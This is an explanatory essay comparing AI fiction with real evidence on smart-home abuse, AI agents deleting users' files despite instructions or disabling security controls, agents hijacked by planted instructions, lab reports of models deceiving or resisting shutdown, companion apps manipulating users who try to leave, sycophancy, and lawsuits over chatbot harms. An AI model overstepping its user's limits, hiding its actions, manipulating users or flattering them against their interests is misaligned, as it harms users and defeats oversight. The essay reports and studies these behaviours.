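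More recent figures suggest that the wider problem is large, although they don't isolate smart homes. Refuge, a British charity for survivors of domestic abuse, has a specialist team for technology-related and economic abuse. Brodie's *Lessons from the Frontline* reports that referrals to that team rose by 78% between the financial years 2024/25 and 2025/26, and describes abusers manipulating smart bulbs and secretly using smart assistants. The rise may be partly because more people know about the team. In Australia, eSafety's *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control* cites a representative survey of over 4,500 adults in which 51% had experienced some form of abuse through technology. Of those, 37% said it had happened in a relationship with a current or former partner. That is about 19% of all the adults surveyed, but it includes abuse by text message and social media.

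Outsiders can also take over household devices. *A Systematic Review on Crimes facilitated by Consumer Internet of Things Devices* (2025) lists blackmail, fraud, stalking and property damage among the crimes that such devices make possible. Broadly, the intruder either gains access to the account that controls a device or gets the device to accept a false command. An intruder can also hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in the emails or web pages it reads. A hijacked assistant would look much like a rogue one to its owners, but it would be pursuing the intruder's aims.

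### What have agents done against their users' wishes?

The real events closest to fiction's disobedient household machines involve agents with access to someone's files or email. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, who works at Meta on alignment (making AI do what people intend), connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her inbox. She told it to suggest what to delete but to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting emails anyway. Messages from her phone didn't stop it, so she ran to the computer hosting it, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026).

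The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a smaller test inbox. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so when there is too much, the software around the model condenses or drops some of it. Yue's instruction to wait seems to have been lost this way, leaving the model with a request to sort out an inbox and no rule against acting on it. When Yue asked whether it remembered the rule, the agent replied that it did and had broken it. This apparent confession is poor evidence of what happened earlier, because the model produced it in the same way as any other text.

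In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to renumber some pages. Claude deleted his autumn syllabus and a year of constitutional law lecture notes (Cross, 2026, *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*). Baude recovered the files because Dropbox, his online storage service, kept older versions where Claude couldn't reach them. The cause is less clear than in Yue's case. The agent's apology, part of which appears in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, attributes the deletion to carelessness but doesn't explain how it happened.

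In a third case, from September 2026, the coding agent Claude Code reportedly deleted about 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds, although the developer had told it to change only a test copy. The copy contained a Windows junction, a folder that links to another place on the disk, and Claude treated the files at the linked location as part of the copy. Cross and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attribute the loss to the agent's handling of such links. The files belonged to a software project, but the same ordinary mistake could delete family photographs.

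Deletion is the best-documented kind of unwanted action. Detailed public accounts of agents sending messages or spending money without permission are harder to find.

Larger collections show that agents exceed their instructions in many ways. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies the failures that users describe when they hand work to agents. It counts 498 instances (7.5%) of agents acting outside the task and 276 (4.2%) of agents taking a serious or hard-to-reverse step without asking. Unnecessary requests for permission were much rarer, at 81 (1.2%), although people are surely more likely to complain online about a lost file than about an extra question. In another 88 (1.3%), the agent bypassed or disabled a security control to get on with its task, which is nearly the same reason Leinster's Joe switches off the censor circuits.

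Agents may fail to ask for permission because they have to work out for themselves when they need it. *DelegationBench* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. An agent can reasonably move a file to the bin, where it can stay for 30 days, but needs the user's permission to delete it permanently. The instruction doesn't mention this difference. In the benchmark's tests, presenting the same decision in equivalent ways changed how often a single model chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points. Models also checked with the user less often when carrying out a task than their judgments of proposed actions would suggest.

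Researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found that agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of thousands of test runs, SmarterArticles reports. That figure isn't the chance that an agent will misbehave in ordinary home use. Tests in this field often put agents under pressure on purpose. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), for example, bases its scenarios on real cases of overreach and labels each by the pressure that triggered it. Most of these triggers are benign, meaning that they could arise in normal work without anyone trying to trick the agent.

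Some cases don't look like simple accidents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue, lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. It scores each for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to hide this). Twenty-five involve both to some degree. The OECD's AI-generated summary *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) describes a separate study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The study collected nearly 700 cases of chatbots and agents ignoring instructions, evading safeguards or deceiving people, including deletions of emails and files. Like the incident databases, neither collection can show how often such things happen.

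The cause in these cases is closer to "With Folded Hands" than to *Demon Seed*, because an agent pursues the job it was given past the point where its user would have stopped it. But losing a year of notes is a very different harm from losing one's freedom. Comparing only the harms would therefore find no match for Williamson's story here, even though it describes a similar mechanism.

### Does the rogue-AI plot draw attention to the wrong danger?

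Someone expecting a jealous machine would look for signs of hostility, but none of the three deletions required hostility. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* says that agents "need no independent agenda to cause damage" if they have a broad goal and access to real systems. Even so, its headline and the one about Baude's notes both use "rogue", and the latter also uses "accidentally".

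In smart homes, the threat comes from people who use the devices to abuse others in their household, rather than from the assistant itself, as in fiction. About half of the participants Stephenson and colleagues interviewed said that connected devices fade into the background, so survivors may not think of them as possible tools of abuse. In *User Perceptions of Smart Home IoT Privacy* (2018), people with smart homes worried about hackers, governments and companies, but none mentioned that one member of a household might use the devices against another. The researchers warned that this lack of concern did not reflect what users in general experience, partly because people at risk at home are less likely to volunteer for such studies.

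This is only indirect evidence against the fiction. The people in the 2018 study overlooked domestic abuse, but they weren't worrying about rogue machines either, and nobody tested whether films had shaped their fears. They may have overlooked abuse because they had no experience of it. To show that rogue-AI stories were responsible, a researcher would have to find that people who had seen them paid less attention to partners, passwords and permissions than people who hadn't.

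The opposing view is that the takeover in these stories may still happen. In laboratory tests, AI models have sometimes deceived people or resisted attempts to correct them or shut them down. Household products have only recently become able to act on people's accounts, so the lack of a real case like *Demon Seed* may be due mostly to the limits of earlier assistants. The incidents of deception outside the laboratory make this view harder to dismiss.

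The laboratory evidence has critics too. ML Safety Newsletter describes a paper in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, objects that some claims about scheming AI depend on anecdotes. The newsletter also reports that current models often fail to pursue a goal consistently over a long period. That would hinder any plan like AIA's, which takes months of coordinated lies. Deleting an inbox requires much less consistency, and inconsistent models can still be difficult to stop.

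The two views support some of the same protections for a household. An agent is safer if it can't permanently delete anything without approval and if its user can stop it from a phone, whether the danger is a forgotten instruction or a hidden aim. Baude's backup would have survived a malicious agent as well as a clumsy one, provided the agent couldn't access it.

How far to trust an agent's own account of its work depends on whether error is the only danger. If it is, a list of completed actions written by the agent may be enough to find the mistake, but if agents sometimes conceal what they do, the record has to be kept where they can't edit it. The survivor with the video doorbell had the same problem with her partner, who could delete the log that would have shown him watching.

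## Did fiction foresee that people would come to depend on chatbots?

Fiction foresaw that people would become attached to talking machines and got several details right, but it was much less accurate about how such attachments end. In *Her*, the machine leaves its user, whereas in real life companies have withdrawn chatbots from people who wanted to keep them.

### Dependence in the stories

In "The Machine Stops", the Machine does so much for people that they rarely leave their underground rooms. Vashti lectures from her room and knows several thousand people but hardly ever meets one. Her son Kuno wants to see her in person, which she finds distasteful. Everyone's body has grown weak, so Kuno has to build up his muscles by pacing the platform outside his room before he can climb to the surface. Nobody understands the whole Machine any more. When the music falters and the bathwater begins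 to smell, people complain to a committee and then get used to it. Finally the light and air fail, and they die. The Machine isn't trying to harm anyone, but people have lost the skill to live without it, and nearly all have lost the wish to.

In the love story *Her*, Theodore Twombly is in the middle of a divorce when he installs an operating system that names itself Samantha and starts by sorting out his email. They soon become a couple. Samantha composes music, wonders what having a body would be like and develops interests that Theodore can't share. She eventually admits that she is talking to 8,316 other people and is in love with 641 of them. Then she and the other operating systems leave for somewhere people can't follow.

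In "Be Right Back", Martha buys a copy of her dead partner, Ash, which begins as text, then gains his voice and later a body. Unlike Ash, the copy does whatever Martha wants. When she tells it to jump off a cliff, it is ready to jump, and it pleads for its life only after she says that Ash would have. Years later, she still keeps it in the attic.

*Her* is right about how an attachment can begin. Theodore wants a useful product, and the intimacy comes later, through long conversations with something that is always available. The film is also right that the same system talks to many people at once, although its figure of 8,316 now looks small. It is wrong about Samantha's independence. There is no documented case of a companion chatbot leaving a user for reasons of its own. Most companion apps earn money from subscriptions, extra purchases or advertising, so their makers have reason to keep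 people talking. The company that sells Samantha barely appears in the film, and it never charges Theodore for an upgrade or changes her personality overnight. "Be Right Back" is closer to real products, since the copy has no desires of its own and the service keeps selling Martha a better version.

### How strong are real attachments?

Using AI for company is fairly common. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 adults chosen to resemble the UK population. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Much like Theodore in *Her*, most of these users had turned to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than products built for companionship.

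Strong attachment seems to be rarer. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used a language model to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of these cues. In the study's November 2024 survey, which received 4,076 replies, only a minority of even the heaviest users of voice mode thought of ChatGPT as a friend. Respondents had chosen to answer a pop-up, so they may not represent ChatGPT's users as a whole.

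The same two institutions ran a trial of how regular use affects people. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

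On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month but also socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes. People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it. But they chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes, and someone having a bad month may well talk for longer. Contrary to the plot of *Her*, people whom the researchers assigned to personal topics showed slightly less emotional dependence than those with a free choice, although they were also slightly lonelier.

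To test cause and effect, Kirk and colleagues controlled how friendly the chatbot was. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. They found a direction in those numbers that corresponds to relationship-seeking talk, such as joking, expressing emotion and claiming to have had personal experiences. By adding or subtracting this direction at different strengths, they made five versions of one model, from very cold to very warm. Each of the 2,028 participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

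After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment to the warm versions grew, however. Participants who used them reported more sadness when conversations ended than those with cold versions did (about 6 points more on average), and the sadness increased over the month. Moderate warmth had the strongest effect, while the warmest version put some people off. The typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that moderate level.

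By the end, 23% of all participants wanted the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one extra person falls into this pattern for every 23 who get a warm version instead of a cold one. The pattern resembles Martha's attachment in "Be Right Back" to a copy that no longer satisfies her. But the story is an outcome match, because her attachment comes from grief for a particular man, while the participants' came from a month of friendly conversation with an AI. None of these trials tested a chatbot that imitates someone who has died.

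Warmth also affected what people believed about AI in general. At the end of the month, participants who had used warm versions scored about 5 points higher than those who had used cold ones on belief that AI really is conscious, and 11 points higher on belief that it seems conscious. The researchers measured these beliefs only at the end, so the figures are differences between groups, not changes in each person. Most participants still thought that AI was not conscious. In a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, warmth made no significant difference to belief in real consciousness a month later. *Her* leaves little doubt that Samantha has a mind, while in the trial a friendlier manner was enough to make people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI has one.

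A conversation with a chatbot can also make the next one more likely. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose a human or an AI to talk to about an emotional experience, then assigned them one at random. Only people who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. But five minutes with the AI made people more willing to choose it in future, including those who had asked for a human. Shi and colleagues also reanalysed the 981-person trial and found that daily chats had shifted preferences from people towards AI, but only when the chats became personal.

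### Do chatbots make people less lonely?

Companion chatbots can help people for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to one every day for a week were less lonely after the conversations than before them. Their loneliness scores dropped by about 7.6 points from a starting average of 36.6, and the conversations helped more than they had expected. In interviews for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), most young adults in relationships with AI partners said the relationship had improved their well-being, often because they felt understood and supported. But one participant had stopped taking medication and given up therapy after an AI companion helped him manage stress.

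The benefit looks smaller when researchers give a comparison group something else to do. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 new university students each spent two weeks either texting another first-year student, talking to a supportive chatbot called Sam or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, and students were in a better mood after talking to it than after journaling. But only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that people also need the chance to give support, which a chatbot can't offer. The researchers add that a chatbot companion might do more for isolated people, such as some elderly adults, than for students surrounded by possible friends.

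Another trial found neither benefit nor harm on average. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games every day for 21 days. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the 183 participants showed no overall difference in loneliness or relationships with other people. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. A trial of this size could miss a small effect, and people who agree to talk to an assigned chatbot may not resemble those who seek one out.

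*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app with millions of chatbot characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had stayed heavily involved with chatbots spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. These links were weak, and the second survey measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same time, so unhappiness could have led people to see less of their friends and talk more to chatbots.

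*Her* similarly leaves open whether Theodore's relationship with Samantha is bad for him. She cheers him up and gets his letters published, while his ex-wife accuses him of avoiding real feelings. In both the film and real life, people grow attached through personal conversation with a responsive machine that is always available. *Her* therefore matches the real cause of attachment, although there is still little evidence that attachment harms most people. These trials can't rule out rare and severe outcomes, such as the deaths and delusions that plaintiffs in some lawsuits attribute to chatbots.

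### Is there any sign of "The Machine Stops"?

The best evidence on Forster's plot comes from an experiment that took AI away from its users. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and a fifth had never used AI socially.

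Participants who went without AI for two weeks became less lonely than the comparison group by 0.10 standard deviations, a small change that would move someone from the 50th to roughly the 46th percentile of loneliness. They also saw more people in person. When asked how their social lives had changed, about 8% mentioned turning to friends, relatives or colleagues for things they would otherwise have asked an AI, and 42% described little or no change. Two weeks after they could use AI again, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 participants answered that survey.

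A chatbot can therefore affect loneliness even when people don't use it for companionship. Someone who can ask it every question about a recipe or a spreadsheet has less reason to ask a neighbour. Vashti's world is similar because the Machine meets every need that might have brought people together. The grade for this part of the story is a cause match, though in a very mild form.

Loss of skill is harder to grade. At the later survey, people who had given up AI for two weeks felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the comparison group, by 0.18 standard deviations on each measure. This difference was absent when the two weeks ended. Zhao and colleagues asked how capable people felt but didn't test what they could do, so the result doesn't show that AI had weakened anyone's abilities. Participants seem to have coped quite well without AI, as the time they spent working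 didn't change significantly. However, the trial took only people willing to give up AI for 40 dollars a week, which probably left out some of the most dependent. Forster's ending, in which people die because the machine fails, has not happened.

### How do companion apps keep people talking?

Unlike Samantha, who says goodbye to Theodore, some real companion chatbots make it hard for users to say goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested this with six popular apps. GPT-4o, posing as a user, exchanged four messages with a chatbot before the researchers sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app. The abstract calls these "real farewells", although none came from a real user trying to leave.

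In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The most common kind made users feel that they were leaving too soon. Others suggested that the chatbot would suffer or hinted that the user was about to miss something interesting. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health, gave no manipulative replies, so this behavior isn't inevitable. The audit can't establish whether the other companies intended these replies or whether the replies came from training and from dramatic characters that users had created.

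De Freitas and colleagues then tried the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a polite farewell or a manipulative one. Those who received the polite farewell sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. Those to whom the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing sent 3.60 and stayed for 98 seconds. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra messages. Many people stayed out of politeness, and one reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". In a later experiment, the same tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that uses them may lose customers in the long run.

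In about 5% of the conversations with the five apps, the replies were closer to harassment. The chatbot claimed to restrain the user physically, for instance by grabbing their arm, or refused them permission to leave. Complaints of sexual harassment are older. In 2025, researchers at Drexel University reported that about 800 of some 35,000 negative reviews of the companion app Replika in Google's app store described unwanted sexual behaviour by the chatbot. Some users said that it continued after they had told it to stop. Negative reviews can't establish how common this was, and the later audit tested only goodbyes, so it can't show whether sexual harassment has become rarer.

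The closest story is *Demon Seed*, in which Proteus assaults Susan, but at most the outcomes match. Unlike Proteus, a companion app can produce a sexual or threatening message without wanting anything, and its user can delete the app.

### What happens when a company withdraws a companion?

In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play from its chatbots. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes earlier research in which users experienced the change as the death of their companion and accused the company of betrayal. The company restored the feature to existing customers the following month. When another app, Soulmate, shut down, some users mourned, while others tried to recreate their companions on a different service.

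The loss of GPT-4o was different because OpenAI withdrew only the model, and ChatGPT itself continued to operate. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. At the launch event, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and one student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, the company brought GPT-4o back as an option.

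Lai's team read 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One person who used it as a partner in a creative business called its sudden removal a huge blow. This is a small, real counterpart to the Machine stopping, although GPT-4o was removed deliberately and the Machine broke down. The posts came from 381 accounts, and people often exaggerate in public protests, so they can't show how most users felt.

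The dispute continued after GPT-4o returned. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models had more of the warmth people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025, so even 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users objected partly because they found the newer model cold.

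For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and used a language model to sort them. Posting peaked around GPT-4o's final retirement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, and 29% mentioned users' rights. The 28% that said nothing else could properly replace it overlap with these groups. Very few posts were mainly about finding an alternative. OpenAI told users in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that software developers could still use the retired models, but Wu notes that the version of GPT-4o closest to the one in ChatGPT was no longer available to developers four days later.

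The ending of *Her* is graded an outcome match. Theodore and the users of GPT-4o both lose something they loved, but Samantha chooses to leave, whereas OpenAI decided to withdraw GPT-4o. Theodore has no way to keep Samantha, while GPT-4o's users got it back once by complaining. A company can also give people more than two weeks' notice or let them take their conversations elsewhere.

Keeping a companion available isn't always kinder, though. OpenAI listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, so the company saw part of what some users missed as a risk. The posts in Wu's and Lai's studies record how people felt about losing GPT-4o, but neither study tracked whether they were better or worse off without it.

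## Did fiction foresee chatbots that agree with users to their harm?

Isaac Asimov wrote about this failure in his 1941 story "Liar!". A robot tells people what they want to hear because it must not hurt them, but they act on its answers and get hurt anyway. Few later writers took up the idea, although it describes real chatbots better than most stories about jealous or power-hungry machines do. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of truth or the user's good.

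### How chatbots learn to agree

Sycophancy comes largely from the human ratings that companies use to tune chatbots. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined a large set of these ratings and found that agreement with the user's own views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Some raters chose a well-written answer that repeated a user's mistake over a correct one.

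Training can then magnify the preference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that raters choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time and that the model gives agreeable and frank answers equally often before tuning. A program that learns from these choices would score the agreeable answer higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. The usual method pushes the model towards high scores, while a penalty of strength β keeps it close to its earlier behaviour. The best compromise multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.20/β). If β is 0.1, those odds rise from even to about 7.4 to 1, so the model now gives the agreeable answer 88% of the time.

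Sharma's team found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user doubted its correct answer.

Long conversations make the problem worse because a model writes each reply as a continuation of everything before it. Suppose a man writes that his neighbours are watching him, and the chatbot answers that his suspicion is reasonable. Later replies then build on both messages. After hundreds of messages, most of the conversation may describe the surveillance as fact, and stored notes can carry that claim into the next conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones.

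### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise. In one, ChatGPT called a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius". More worryingly, the model also endorsed people's anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained the error in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and early users seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt its manner was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

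User approval is a poor way to catch this fault, since people tend to approve of flattery. The rollback removed one unusually flattering version of GPT-4o, but the model stayed in ChatGPT, with one short break, until February 2026. Many of the lawsuits against OpenAI concern this model.

### What does flattery do to people?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured some of the effects in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering model or a franker one.

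People who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they judged its answers better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. A company that trains models on such judgments will therefore tend to produce more flattery. The experiment measured what people intended to do after a single conversation, so it can't show whether the quarrels lasted longer.

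Agreement is more dangerous when the user has lost touch with reality. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told his companion on the app Replika that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. He later entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and in 2023 a court sentenced him to nine years. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as one in which an AI companion actively encouraged a plan. But Chail had begun preparing before he downloaded the app, so the chatbot can't have given him the idea.

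### Asimov's lying robot

In "Liar!", an unexplained manufacturing fault leaves the robot Herbie able to read minds. Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist at the company that made it, is secretly in love with a younger colleague, Milton Ashe. Herbie tells her that Ashe loves her too, and she begins to wear make-up. Then Ashe shows her the plans of a house he wants to buy because he is marrying someone else.

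Herbie also tells the mathematician Peter Bogert that the director, Alfred Lanning, has resigned and chosen him as successor. Bogert starts defying Lanning to his face, then learns that Lanning has no intention of leaving.

Calvin works out that Herbie is following the First Law, which forbids Asimov's robots to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. Unlike other robots, Herbie can foresee disappointment, so it counts hurt feelings as harm and avoids any truth that would cause them. In revenge, Calvin points out to Herbie that Lanning and Bogert want to know what went wrong in the factory but would be humiliated if a machine told them. Because Herbie will hurt them whether it answers or stays silent, its mind breaks down permanently.

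Herbie knows the truth and lies, whereas a language model may have no firm answer to hide. Herbie's lies also come from one rule applied too widely, while a chatbot's flattery comes from the combined tastes of many raters. But both designs favour answers that please people in the moment and take too little account of what happens when people act on them. OpenAI's first explanation of the GPT-4o update was very close to Calvin's diagnosis. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

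"Liar!" is therefore a cause match. Herbie is a factory accident, like Joe in Leinster's story, which got only an outcome match. But Joe's accident produces the dangerous behaviour itself, while Herbie's only lets it see what people want to hear. The rule that makes Herbie lie is built into every robot the company sells. User ratings and stored notes give an ordinary chatbot a crude version of Herbie's ability. Since the problem isn't confined to one machine, destroying a single robot wouldn't help ChatGPT's users, but it would help them if answers were judged by their later effects.

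### Why did later fiction prefer hostile machines?

Asimov was tired of stories in which robots destroy their makers, so he usually wrote about harm caused by well-meant rules. Later films had a practical reason to return to villains, because human flatterers in drama, such as Iago in *Othello*, nearly always want something, and audiences expect the same of a flattering machine. The assistant in *AfrAId* charms a family at first, then turns out to want control.

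Sycophancy is also hard to film because the victim enjoys it. Nothing looks wrong until the person acts on a false belief, and then someone has to explain why the machine encouraged that belief. Asimov avoids this problem by putting all the characters in one workplace, where they discover the lies as soon as they talk to each other. These are guesses about writers' reasons, though they fit what Noessel says about exposition.

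"Be Right Back" comes closer than most fiction to foreseeing chatbots that agree with users to their harm, but in the story the copy's obedience is a sign that it isn't really Ash, and the copy never encourages Martha in a dangerous mistake.

The television series *Pluribus*, which began in November 2025, has a more exact picture of an agreeable chatbot, although the character that resembles one is not a machine. A virus from space joins nearly all of humanity into one contented mind, which is desperate to please the few people who are immune. One of them, the novelist Carol Sturka, asks it for a hand grenade and gets one. When she asks what it thinks of her romantic fantasy novels, it ranks them with Shakespeare. Several critics have compared this mind to ChatGPT, but the series' creator, Vince Gilligan, has said that he had the idea years before ChatGPT and wasn't thinking of AI. The series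 may help viewers recognise sycophancy, but it appeared after the GPT-4o update, so it can't count as a prediction.

### What do the families allege, and what have courts decided?

By the end of 2025, at least ten lawsuits accused OpenAI or Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, of causing serious harm. They involved six adults and four minors, seven of whom had died by suicide, according to the psychiatrist Joe Pierre in an interview (Frances and Pierre, 2026). As of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), an app maker's summary of court dockets. The suits' claims about the chatbots' role therefore remain allegations.

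In October 2024, Megan Garcia filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, alleging that the Character.AI app caused the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that he became addicted to the app, fell in love with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, withdrew from his family and quit basketball. A therapist diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder but, according to the complaint, didn't know about the app and blamed social media.

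The companies argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all the claims, and that an app isn't a product under product liability law. Google, which Garcia also sued, said it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims go ahead (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, 2025). At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the order didn't establish any of them.

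Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that point. The companies had compared the chatbots to video game characters but had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. The order also treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in its design rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia's examples of defects included the lack of an age check and the characters' human mannerisms.

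That distinction would be awkward to apply to sycophancy. A company's training produces the tendency to agree, which sounds like a design defect, but the user encounters it only as words. The Florida court never had to decide the question. Character.AI said it looked forward to defending the case on its merits, Futurism reported, but in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). They did not disclose the terms, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*. On 15 October 2026, Moen reports, the plaintiffs dismissed the case with prejudice, so they can't bring the same claims again. Character Technologies had filed for bankruptcy a few days earlier, as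 Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the suit also accuses OpenAI of blocking requests for copyrighted material while choosing not to block conversations about self-harm. TechCrunch's *Seven more families are now suing OpenAI over ChatGPT’s role in suicides* reports that ChatGPT sometimes urged him to seek professional help or call a helpline, but that he got round its safeguards.

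OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In a November 2025 court filing, the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had shown signs of risk long before he used ChatGPT, and that he had violated the company's terms of use. Both sides can cite the same chat logs because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and do harm in another.

In February 2026 a judge brought the Raine case together with eleven others. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), paused the cases until a single judge could take over and made no finding about ChatGPT. The plaintiffs who requested it allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to create psychological dependency, partly through "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions". According to *The 12 Cases Consolidated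 as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, their motion discusses eight cases, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The post also warns that the motion is a partisan account.

In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits that it expected to join the group. One concerns a 15-year-old boy who died by suicide after what the lawyers describe as months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. The plaintiffs in the other two survived what their lawyers call AI-induced psychosis. In one of these cases, the lawyers allege that ChatGPT exploited a woman's longing to communicate with someone who had died. State attorneys general have brought separate suits against OpenAI.

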